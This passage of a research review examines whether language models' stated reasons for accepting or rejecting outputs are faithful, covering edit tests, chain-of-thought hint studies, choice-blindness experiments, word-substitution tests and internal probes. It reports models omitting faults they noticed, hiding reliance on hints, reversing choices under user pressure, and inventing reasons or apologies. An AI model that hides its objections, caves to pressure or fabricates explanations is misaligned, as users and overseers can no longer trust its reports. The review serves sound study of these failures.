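The stated reasons in those cases may still have been faithful, because a model may have had several grounds for rejecting an output and mentioned only one. If a job applicant lacks both a licence and a degree, and the rejection letter mentions only the licence, getting the licence won't change the outcome, even though its absence counted. The test detects a reason only if removing it would change the decision, so it can miss one that contributed alongside others.

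The result did not clearly replicate. With six options, the effect in the same models was weaker and not statistically significant after correction, and in the other three models it was weaker still. However, every comparison in the top row points in the same direction, and the third part had too few cases to distinguish a small effect from none. Its three models were also all versions of Qwen or built on Qwen, so they were a narrow test of whether the effect generalises.

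The strongest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence to an option, so it is unrelated to the models' reasons. With six options, adding the sentence to the rejected rival made the model switch to it in 36 cases where adding the same sentence to an unmentioned option did not have the same effect. The reverse happened in 9 cases. The most likely explanation is that models name their second choice when asked what they ruled out. Before any edit, the rival had on average about 2.4 times the probability of the unmentioned option, so a small change could make it the top choice. Rastogi tested this explanation on cases where the two options started with similar probabilities, but there were too few to settle it.

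An experimenter who added only the missing fact, and never an unrelated sentence, would therefore sometimes credit the reason with a change in the choice that any edit would have caused. Testing an unrelated sentence removes most of this problem, but the control is imperfect because the sentence came from outside the question's own set of profiles and so read less naturally than the named fact. In the one-third of cases where the two sentences were closest in fluency, the odds ratio in the first part fell to 2.0 and was no longer significant.

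New information can also make a different answer correct, and a model should then switch to it. If this explained the result, the effect should have been concentrated in questions about which event came first, where an added date could matter. But in the first part of the run, the effect was larger in the other questions.

The choice of measurement also affected the result. Rastogi measured both the model's written choice and the probability it gave to each option's letter. In the film example, the probability of A rose from 5.5% to 7.9% after the sentence about the director's death and to 8.9% after the one about football, but only the sentence about the death changed the written choice. Across the study, the two measures gave the same result on whether the named fact had a larger effect than the unrelated sentence, but often gave different results for the effect of location. An early version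 of the scoring software also recorded the rejected option as the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked. If this error had not been corrected, the study would have reported six significant results instead of four.

The study has one author and used one dataset of questions about people and films, drawn from Wikipedia, and models of at most 14 billion parameters. Rastogi supplied the candidates, whereas a model that rejects its own draft for lacking a source or a worked example could have included the missing item itself. Nobody in these studies has run the same test on drafts, though it would be simple. The experimenter would add the source to the rejected draft, add an irrelevant sentence to a second copy, and ask the model to choose again.

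Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision. The second run is a new decision, and a model may respond in the second run to a fact it never considered in the first.

### Objections that never reach the answer

A model can also find a defect and leave it out of its reply. In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) gave models recommendation requests that contained a faulty premise. A user might ask for a book with type larger than 12 points when the catalogue does not record type size, or claim to dislike a genre they have always rated highly. Three language models judged whether each response identified the problem, and for seven of the models tested they also judged the chain of thought.

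In 6,625 responses, or 26.9% of those where the reasoning identified the faulty premise, the final answer did not mention it. The rate ranged from 19.9% for GPT-5.5 to 30.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On 400 requests with no fault, models wrongly objected in only 0.55% of answers, so caution about raising false objections does not fully explain the omissions.

The omissions were concentrated in requests that left out something needed for a definite choice. In one, a user wants a weight bench for heavy lifting that will support "my weight and the plates I'm using", but doesn't give a number. Models noticed this kind of problem less often than any other, and when they did notice it, they left it out of the answer 73% of the time. That may be reasonable, because if one bench has a documented limit of 600 pounds and the other has no documented limit, recommending the first without asking for a number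 would suit most people. But even when these requests are excluded, models didn't mention about 19% of the faults they noticed.

The gap between the reasoning and the answer was wider when the reasoning was longer. Among the shortest tenth of each model's reasoning texts, 69% noted the fault, as did 56% of the corresponding answers. Among the longest tenth, the figures were 70% and 39%. A model that reasons for longer seems more likely to leave its objection out of the answer, although harder requests may cause both the longer reasoning and the omission.

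These faults were in the user's request, so the figures do not show how often models notice errors in their own drafts and pass them anyway. But a model can also do this when judging its own solution. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested models on problems that a planted flaw made impossible to solve. Some models noted the flaw and still submitted a solution. The scoring counts these responses as failures to reject but records that the model recognised the flaw. It also separates rejections that name the planted flaw from those that only cite the difficulty of the calculation.

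Whether a model reports a flaw may depend on the answer format. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 18 flawed problems about spinning disks. When the model had to give a single status for the whole problem, it rejected 13. When it could give a separate status for each quantity, it rejected 17 and correctly kept the one quantity that could still be calculated. It raised no false alarms on 18 sound problems in either format. The difference in rejections could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and the single-status format had produced only nine rejections in an earlier run. Still, the result suggests that some apparent failures to find a flaw occur because the format has no suitable place to report it.

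A model can object to an answer and then leave it unchanged when revising. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), 41% of a model's rejections of its own answers led to no change in the revised answer, compared with 14% when a model from another family reviewed the answers.

### What the chain of thought leaves out

If objections often appear in the reasoning but not in the answer, a developer might look for the real reasons in the chain of thought. A common way to test whether the chain of thought contains them is to add a hint that changes the model's answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026) ran this test in *Lie to Me* on 12 open reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with hints that pointed to a wrong option. One hint was a statement that a Stanford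 professor favoured the option, and another was a supposed grading key. If the model switched to the suggested option, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

It did so in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to size. A user who read only the final answer might not have known this, since a rough keyword count found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of the final answers.

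One text hint told the model that it had picked the suggested option when answering the same question in an earlier conversation. Of the text hints, this one was the closest to a test of judging one's own work, and it was the least acknowledged. The model acknowledged its influence in only 35.5% of the cases where it changed the answer. Kumaran and colleagues had found that a model sticks to an answer when the prompt shows it as the model's own. Young's result suggests that a model influenced in this way will often give some other reason for its choice.

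These rates depend heavily on how the researcher counts acknowledgements. Young's second method, which counted certain key phrases as an acknowledgement and used a panel of three models to judge unclear cases, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the hint about the professor, the first method gave 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%. The first method was meant to catch texts that mention the professor, dismiss the professor's view and then adopt it anyway.

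The best-known earlier figures, from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), were much lower, at 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rise is therefore weak evidence that models have become more candid.

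Tests that use hints can show that a model left out a reason, but not whether the reasons it stated affected its answer. Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested this more directly in *RFEval* by starting a model's chain of thought with a flawed argument for an answer it had not given before, then letting it continue. To count as faithful, the model had to meet two conditions. First, its reasoning and answer had to agree, both with and without the planted argument, unless it explained why it had changed its position. Second, the planted argument had to change either the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer.

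Across 12 open models, 49.7% of outputs failed. Most failures were mismatches, such as reasoning that supported one answer followed by a different answer with no explanation. They were most common in mathematics and code. More accurate models were not reliably more faithful.

The second condition is poorly suited to self-critique. A model that spots the planted mistake, explains what is wrong with it and returns to its original answer has done what a good critic should do, but it fails under the definition because its conclusion has not changed. The mismatches are better evidence that written reasoning can have no effect on the answer, since in those cases the model gave an answer that contradicted its own argument.

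### Explanations that predict other decisions

Tests that use hints and planted arguments look for particular failures, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that these tests lose their value as models learn to avoid those failures. They instead test how much an explanation tells a reader about the model's other decisions. If a model says that a patient probably has heart disease because of his age, a reader should expect a different answer for a much younger patient who is otherwise the same.

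The researchers had 18 models make 7,000 pairs of two-way decisions, mostly about people described by a short list of features, such as whether an employee was likely to resign. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five other models then tried to predict the second decision from the first, once with the model's explanation and once without. The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

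(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has closed 6 of the remaining 20 points, or 30%. In the actual results, every model's explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap and raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

An explanation might help only because it describes how any sensible judge would decide. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from a different model that had made the same decision. The model's own explanations were more useful, even when the other model was stronger. They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that an outsider lacks.

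Between 5% and 15% of explanations were badly misleading, meaning that all five predictors made wrong predictions after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Its first explanation was clear and principled, but would have led a reader to expect the car to continue straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

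An explanation written after the verdict can also pass this test, although it cannot have influenced that verdict. If an evaluator rejects short essays and then writes that it did so because they were short, a reader can use that explanation to predict its next verdict. The test measures whether the explanation matches the way the model decides. That may be enough for predicting which drafts a system will reject, but it doesn't establish why the system rejected a particular draft.

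The results of Mayne and colleagues and of Rastogi are compatible, as both suggest that stated reasons carry some information about what would change a decision but leave most of it unexplained. Mayne and colleagues had the easier cases, because each consisted of a few named features that an explanation could list, while the quality of an essay or a design is harder to break into such a list.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection and that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit them. One objection is that the same model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. A verdict that changes after an edit therefore proves little, because it might have changed anyway. Rastogi avoided this problem by removing the randomness. A system that draws several candidates usually cannot do that, so a test of its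 reasons would have to repeat each question many times and compare how often each verdict occurs with and without the edit.

### Training models to disclose their reasons

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used prediction to train a model. They added cues to questions, such as the user's opinion of the answer, and had the model answer with and without the cue. A second model, the simulator, read the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicted the first model's answer to the version without the cue. A correct prediction meant that the reasoning had shown whether the cue affected the answer.

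When the simulator's prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to state the influence openly, with up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction. Training then made the successful versions more likely and the misleading ones less likely. It also discouraged the model from attributing its decision to a cue that had not affected it.

On a set of logic questions, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator could identify from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. On a general knowledge test, using a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, the trained gpt-oss-120b scored 35 points higher than the best result from changing its reasoning effort. The gains were only about two points when the two versions of a question differed in more ordinary ways, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. On some datasets, that gain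 came from more consistent answers rather than more informative reasoning.

In one example, a user says she ate the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and asks whether this was wrong, adding that she thinks the answer is no. Before the training, the model says that the offence was minor and answers no. After the training, it argues that the act was inconsiderate and says that it would answer yes, but that it will adjust its response to agree with her, and it answers no. The stated reason is now faithful, but the decision is no better. Hase and Potts aimed only to make models' reliance on cues visible, not to stop it.

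The training helped little when the cue was evidence against an answer, such as an apparently leaked programmer's comment marking an option as incorrect. A large Qwen model's combined score rose from 34% to 72% with cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% with cues against one. Hase and Potts suspect that this is partly because language models have trouble with negation. A reason for rejecting a candidate is evidence against it, so the training has so far worked least well for the kind of influence that a model would need to disclose when explaining a rejection.

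## Tests that swap the model's choice or alter its text

Another way to test an evaluator's stated reasons is to ask it to explain a choice it didn't make. Suppose an evaluator picked draft B and a user asks why it picked draft A. An accurate evaluator will reply that it picked B. If it instead explains why it chose A, it must have invented the explanation. Psychologists first ran this kind of test on people.

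### Choice blindness in people

Research on invented reasons goes back to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, which Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position. Instead, they cited differences between the stockings. The results show a pattern across the group, but we can't tell from them which people chose by position.

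In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested individual choices by showing 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asking which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) immediately, and at most 26% when later reports were included. They were no better at noticing swaps between very different faces than between similar ones. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

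Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between those and the rest. Some participants cited a feature that only the swapped-in face had, which could not have been their reason for choosing. Others cited a feature of the face they had really chosen, such as a smile when the photograph in their hand showed a solemn woman, so they seem to have been giving their original reason.

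A follow-up paper, *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), compared the wording of 391 explanations on more than thirty measures. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it found no significant differences between explanations of genuine and swapped choices. The same methods did find clear differences between men's and women's explanations, so they could detect at least some differences.

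When the researchers asked participants who had reported nothing whether they would have noticed a swap, 84% said yes. Participants would be unlikely to say this if they had just noticed one and kept quiet. Still, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) presents evidence from pupil measurements and behaviour that people register some swaps without reporting them. People can also make the opposite error. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action.

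In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment but changed how they asked about some of the choices. For these, the experimenter handed the photograph over face down and guided the participant through recalling the moment of choosing. With this method, participants detected 80% of the swaps. When asked in the usual way, they missed most of them, as in the original study. Participants evidently had some memory of their choices that the ordinary question did not bring out. The experimenter used the interview and the face-down photograph together, so the result can't show which one helped.

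### Swapped AI responses

Wu applied the test to people who compare AI responses. Developers use such comparisons to train models to produce the responses people prefer. Fifty online workers each judged twenty pairs. For four of each worker's pairs, the page that asked for a justification showed the response the worker had rejected, under a heading that presented it as their choice. The workers pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps and missed or ignored the other 91%.

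In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant picked a response about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The page then displayed the other response, which wrongly states that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised the displayed response for its "specific and accurate information".

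Only 42 of the 200 justifications drew on the swapped-in response, as this one did. Another 69 matched the response the participant had actually chosen, and 71 were too vague to trace to either. So 62% of the traceable justifications from people who missed the swap fitted their original choice. People failed to object 91% of the time, but they clearly made up a reason far less often. Language models did most of the sorting, so the proportions are approximate.

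Many of the preferences may also have been weak, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

Wu also examined how mislabelled preferences would affect an evaluator trained on them. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of the smaller of two evaluators by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. Swapping half the labels removes all the information from them, and best-of-N selection with the resulting evaluator was no better than picking at random. Yet the score of the selected candidate kept rising as N grew from 1 to 64. Any scoring method, even a random one, would produce this pattern, because the highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of two. Rising scores are therefore no evidence that a system is choosing better candidates. The experiments assume these error rates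 and do not show that annotators mislabel responses that often in practice.

### Telling a model that it chose the other response

Wu then ran a version of the test on 15 language models from eight providers, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Each model chose one response from each of 200 pairs and gave its reasons. The table shows the three main conditions.

| Condition | Model's first reply | User's next message | Result |
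|---|---|---|---|
| Calm false statement | Choice and reasons | Calmly states that the model preferred the other response and asks why | Nine models accept this in at most 1.5% of trials, six in 4.1% to 33.0% |
| Calm false statement, reasons removed | Choice only | Same | Acceptance rises significantly in four models, and six detect nearly every false statement with or without reasons |
| Pressure | Choice and reasons | States the choice correctly, calls the other response much better and asks the model to reconsider | Median acceptance of 91.4% across 13 models |

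Most models did far better than people in the first condition, but their test was much easier because their earlier reply and both labelled responses were still in the conversation. A comparable test for people would leave the chosen photograph on the table, next to a note of the participant's choice and reasons.

In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 corrected 99 of 100 false statements. In the remaining case, it had chosen response B and called A "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred A, it replied that A "stays focused, clear, and relevant" and that B introduced a confusing tangent. Both explanations are fluent, and a reader who saw only the second would have no reason to doubt it.

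### What the models were checking

Wu's second condition tested how models detect a false statement about their choice. The model's first reply contained only a label such as "B", without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5% when its first reply included reasons. Wu concludes that detection relies on "shallow text matching" rather than genuine self-monitoring.

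This fits DeepSeek-R1 and the three other models whose acceptance rose significantly. They had apparently been relying on their written reasons, since a paragraph in favour of B obviously conflicts with a request to praise A. The label recording their choice was still there and contradicted the user just as directly, but these models failed to use it.

Six models still detected nearly every false statement without the reasons, so the conclusion can't apply equally to all 15. Wu suggests that these six went back to the original responses. If they judged the pair again and still preferred B, they would have grounds to object without consulting their earlier reply. They could also have compared the letter in their first reply with the letter in the user's message, a simple text match that would detect every false statement.

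Hiding the label as well would distinguish between these explanations. If the model still rejected the false statement, it would have to be judging the responses again, because it would have no record left to match. Wu did not run this version, but Kumaran and colleagues did something similar when they replaced a model's first answer with "xx".

The distinction between text matching and self-monitoring is also less clear for a model than for a person, who can remember a choice that nobody wrote down. A language model in a conversation works from the text so far, so checking its earlier reply is a sound way to identify what it chose. The finding that some models don't do this reliably is more useful to developers.

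A model that accepts the swapped choice may still have noticed the swap. The user's message asks the model to explain what makes the other response stronger, and a model could comply even with the correct choice in view. Wu's scoring records whether the model objects in its reply, so it can't distinguish a model that missed the discrepancy from one that went along with it.

Wu reports that models accepted false statements more often when their first preference was weak. However, the study counted a preference as strong if it matched the dataset's human label and weak if it did not. That measures agreement with people more directly than how firmly the model held its view.

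### Giving way under pressure

In the pressure condition, the user stated the model's choice correctly, so the model did not need to remember it. The same message called the other response much better and asked the model to reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. (Wu left out the other two because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false statement about their choice.)

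Wu attributes the reversals to compliance because these models abandoned their earlier choice only when the user disagreed. Forgetting can't explain the reversals, since most of the models had corrected the user when the false statement came without pressure, which shows that they could find that choice in the conversation.

A model may also have reversed its choice because a user's opinion is some evidence about which response people prefer. But the user offered no argument, and an unsupported opinion should not overturn nine choices in ten. Suppose half of a typical model's 200 choices were sound. At a reversal rate of 91.4%, it would keep about 17 choices, so even if all of those were sound, it would reverse about 83 of the 100 sound ones. A user who disagrees with a verdict to test it will therefore learn little from seeing the model reverse it.

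The study can't show how much damage the reversals did, because the pairs were labeled with human preferences, not correct answers. It also used only one wording for the pressure.

### Replacing words as the model writes

An experimenter can also alter a model's output while the model is producing it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) asked 19 open models 100 simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", before the model produced the next token, so the model continued from text it had not chosen. Each model went through 10,100 combinations of question and replacement, and three other language models judged the replies.

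The share of replies that mentioned an odd word ranged from 1% for Phi-4 and one of the Gemma 4 models to 46% for Qwen2.5-14B. Fewer than 0.1% of replies overall, and no more than 1.3% for any model, stated that a word had been substituted. Most replies became incoherent, became repetitive or kept returning to the strange word, though 12% to 48% still gave the correct answer, depending on the model.

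Models that commented on the inserted word sometimes took the blame for it. Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered that a week has seven days, and the software then inserted "Rowboat". The model then said it had meant to write "That's all!" and added "My mistake!" Gemma 3 27B claimed it had been trying to be playful, while Qwen2.5-14B blamed a typo in the user's question. Cetoli gives these as examples and does not count how often each kind of excuse occurred.

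The apology is false, but it is a reasonable guess from the text. The model's reply contains an odd word, the conversation shows no sign of outside interference, and slips are much more common than secret substitutions. People would probably make the same guess if they found a strange word in an email they had sent. The model errs by stating the guess as a fact about its intentions. A self-critique that explains how a faulty sentence got into a draft may be the same kind of guess, even when the fault is real.

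The experiment also made accurate reporting difficult. The software kept replacing "the" while the models tried to discuss the problem, so one reply read "Lantern is replaced with lantern". The software left "the" unchanged in some quotations so that models could name the missing word, but many replies had already gone wrong by then. Nobody asked the models whether their text had changed, so the low rate counts only what they reported unprompted.

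Cetoli also measured how unexpected each model's next few words were, given its own predictions. The words became more unexpected after a substitution in all 19 models, which Cetoli interprets as a sign that the models register the interference internally even when they don't mention it. But an odd word makes almost any text harder to continue, whoever wrote it, so the result shows only that the substitution disturbed the models' predictions, not that they detected a word that wasn't their own. Researchers have tested that ability more directly by altering models' internal states.

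### Explanations that follow a random draw

Random token sampling can make a model's choice arbitrary without any deception. Shkolnikov (2026) examined this in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The experimenter gave the model ten numbered options, told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asked which option it had chosen.

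The model's weights and the text before that question were identical in every run, yet the answers spread across the ten options. The differences arose when the software sampled the answer, so no particular choice could have existed before the question.

Once an answer had entered the conversation, the models' later answers favoured the same option in about 99% of cases. When the experimenter asked why they had chosen it, they gave reasons for whichever option the software had drawn.

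Shkolnikov compared this with a condition in which the prompt stated in advance that the secret choice was option 8, chosen because it was even-numbered. The models then gave that choice and reason, so their earlier explanations did not come from a general inability to report reasons. But repeating a reason supplied in the prompt does not show that a model can identify what caused its decision. The paper also gives no rate for either kind of explanation.

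A system that chooses between drafts can face the same problem. Suppose an evaluator has a 60% chance of picking draft A and a 40% chance of picking draft B, and states its choice before its reasons. In about four runs out of ten, it will pick B and then explain why B is better. Those reasons may accurately describe what gave B its 40% chance, but they can't explain why the evaluator picked B in this run and A in another, because only the random draw differed.

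Choosing between drafts is different from picking an arbitrary number. If one draft contains an obvious error, the evaluator may reject it 99% of the time, so the random draw will matter very little. A developer could repeat the evaluation many times to see how much the verdict depends on chance. If the verdict changes from run to run, the reason given for it deserves less trust.

### Fluency as evidence

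If people and models can explain choices they never made as fluently as real ones, fluency is no evidence that an explanation is faithful. It would be evidence only if faithful explanations were more likely than invented ones to be fluent. If both are equally likely to be detailed and confident, a reader who thinks 30% of a system's explanations are faithful should still give a detailed and confident one a 30% chance of being faithful.

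For the same reason, we can't draw the opposite conclusion, that ordinary explanations are invented too. A forged signature that nobody can tell from a real one does not make the real ones forgeries. In reply to critics, Johansson and colleagues concluded only that introspection about some forms of decision may sometimes be invented. They considered it a further, untested hypothesis that ordinary explanations also contain a lot of invention.

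Some evidence counts against the most sceptical reading. Many of Wu's annotators gave reasons that fitted their original choice even when shown the wrong response, and Petitmengin and colleagues' participants could usually recall their choice with help. In Rastogi's test of supplying a missing fact, models' stated reasons sometimes predicted what would change a choice.

An explanation of a swapped choice may be sincere. Wu cites research in which people who accepted a swapped face went on to prefer it in later choices. Their explanation could have been true of their new preference even though it was false about their original decision. Similarly, when a user wrongly tells a model that it chose draft A and the model praises A, it may be evaluating A afresh, and its criticisms of draft B may be correct.

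Developers can have the evaluator write its reasons before its verdict and keep those reasons in the conversation. If a user later asks why it rejected a draft, the evaluator can refer to them, though they may not have affected the verdict.

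## Measurements inside the model

An evaluator's text is only indirect evidence of how it reached its verdict. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record the intermediate numbers it computes and alter them to see whether the verdict changes.

### Probes and steering

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and the last layer's activations determine the probabilities for the next token.

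A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. To build one that predicts correctness, a researcher records the activations h at the end of many answers and labels each answer right or wrong using an answer key. Software then finds weights w and a constant b that make the score w · h + b high for right answers and low for wrong ones. If the probe also works on new answers, the activations contain information about correctness.

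The model may not use this information. An analyst could learn from a shop's receipts that umbrellas sell best on Tuesdays, even if the owner ignores that pattern and orders the same stock every day.

Steering tests whether activations affect what a model does. Researchers add a direction v to the activations h while the model runs, changing them to h + αv. A positive α strengthens whatever v represents, and a negative α weakens it. If the verdict changes, the direction can influence verdicts, but it may not normally do so, because a large change to the activations can put a model in a state it would never reach without steering. Researchers can also switch off a component to test whether the model needs it for the task.

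### Predicting whether an answer is right

A reasoning model often reaches an answer and then tries again, so one chain of thought can contain several intermediate answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict which of these answers were right. They used six open reasoning models on mathematics and logic problems. Software split each chain of thought at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and another language model compared each intermediate answer with the answer key.

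Most probes had an AUROC above 0.7 (guessing would score 0.5) on the kind of problem they were trained on. The probe for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored above 0.9 on competition mathematics, though that test contained only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems. Probes transferred unevenly between subjects. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on school mathematics scored 0.82 on new problems of that kind but only 0.56 on logic puzzles. Even a probe trained on logic puzzles scored only 0.67 on them.

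The probes could also predict correctness before the model had written the answer. For the Llama model on competition mathematics, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a passage of reasoning and peaked at 79% near the end. These figures are hard to interpret, because about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have been almost as accurate as the probe at its peak. The AUROC of 0.84 at the end of the passage is better evidence, though part of that score could come from recognising hard problems.

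Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the Llama model's reasoning as soon as the probe's score for an intermediate answer reached a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. At 0.85, accuracy was 88.2% and the model wrote about 24% fewer. They conclude that reasoning models encode correctness "yet fail to exploit it".

The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the model kept working after reaching answers that a probe could identify as probably right. It does not show the model accepting a wrong answer despite an internal sign of the error. The probe also read the last layer, whose activations are used only to predict the next token, so a signal found there may not reach later reasoning.

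### Switching off the check

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for the components that a model's verdicts depend on. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 20, 14 and 40 can reach 28 with 40 × 14 / 20. The model lists its attempts and labels each one "(this works)" or "(not 28)", so the researchers knew exactly where each verdict occurred in its output.

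Probes at that point were usually more than 90% accurate after the first few layers. In the researchers' examples, adding a probe's direction to the activations could make the model label a wrong attempt as right, or a right one as wrong.

To find where the verdict came from, Lee and colleagues examined the model's 576 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. When an attempt was correct, 33 heads directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt. The researchers switched these heads off on 300 puzzles that the model had solved and correctly marked as solved. The model then almost always failed to recognise its correct solutions and kept trying. Switching off three of the heads had nearly the same effect.

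The researchers also switched off a set of weights in later layers that promote words such as "success". This made the model less certain, but on average its most likely next word was still "this", the start of "this works". The verdict therefore didn't depend entirely on those weights, even though they carried an easily readable sign of correctness.

The label "(not 28)" also gives a brief reason for the rejection. With the heads off, the model rejected even attempts that equaled the target, so it apparently rejects any attempt unless the heads signal a match. Its stated reason would then be false in these cases but still faithful, because the model rejected the attempts for lack of a match signal.

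This is an unusually simple case, because the prompt contains the number needed to tell whether an attempt is right. Even on the same puzzle, checking was harder to disable in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. After the researchers switched off 351 of its 1,920 attention heads, the model usually rejected a correct solution at first, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it. Other parts of the model could evidently repeat the check.

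### Errors corrected without comment

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model's reasoning contains an error that the model never mentions. Models rarely recover from their own errors in a way that is easy to study, so the researchers planted errors. They had GPT-5 write the opening of a solution, get the first calculation wrong and stop there without hinting at the mistake. They then put this text at the start of another model's chain of thought and let that model continue.

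In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted text gave 3 + 4 as 6. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model continued from this text and concluded in its reasoning that Janet earns $20. In its final answer, it worked out 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct total, $18, without mentioning the change.

The three DeepSeek models silently corrected a planted error on 55% to 77% of school mathematics problems, and corrected it openly in their reasoning on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly on 42.7% of the problems and silently on 20.1%.

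Phan and colleagues call this a "hidden critique ability", but the models might have ignored their reasoning and solved the problem again. To test this, the researchers removed the question, leaving only the faulty reasoning, or made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". They also ended the reasoning immediately after the planted error. The table shows how often each model silently reached the right answer.

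| Model | Original test | Question removed | Answer refers to reasoning | Reasoning ends at the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 12.1% | 12.2% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 55.1% | 41.4% | 31.6% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 77.4% | 62.0% | 55.3% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 74.0% | 66.8% | 62.6% | 80.1% |

Silent corrections became less common but did not disappear when the question was missing, so the models were not relying on the question alone. But the faulty reasoning in the ducks example still contained the numbers 3, 4 and 16, and a model could have redone the sum from those without noticing that the earlier total was wrong. Starting again would also explain why the models did so well when their reasoning ended at the error. The results don't show whether a model detected the mistake or made a second attempt and happened not to repeat it.

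Memorised answers are a less likely explanation. When the researchers rewrote the problems with new numbers and settings, the DeepSeek models still silently corrected 69% to 72% of them.

### Strengthening and weakening the signal

To look for an internal signal behind these corrections, Phan and colleagues compared two sets of final answers, all of them right. One set followed sound reasoning, and the other followed reasoning with an uncorrected planted error. They averaged the activations in each set over the same questions and subtracted one average from the other:

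v = average activations after faulty reasoning − average activations after sound reasoning

They call v the critique vector. They converted it into a list of the words it would make more likely, which included "Wait" and "however" for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B.

Subtracting the averages removes much of what the two sets have in common, but the difference may include the effects of faulty reasoning as well as any signal that corrects it. The researchers trained a probe that separated the two sets almost perfectly, then tested it on cases in which the model had not recovered from the planted error. A probe that detected only recovery should have grouped these cases with the ordinary answers. This one labelled 64% to 68% of them as recoveries, so it was responding partly to the error itself.

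A second probe, applied only to runs with planted errors, distinguished those that ended in a right answer from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on school mathematics. This removes the first problem, but the probe read activations from the final answer, when the model was already writing a right or wrong solution, so it may have detected the result of the correction rather than its cause.

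Steering provides better evidence. On the problems with planted errors, Qwen3-4B reached the right answer 77% of the time without steering. Adding the vector raised this to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered it to just above 50%. In one example, the planted text gave 5 × 8 as 30. Without steering, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model confirmed the resulting wrong answer. With the vector added, it corrected the product to 40 and fixed its answer.

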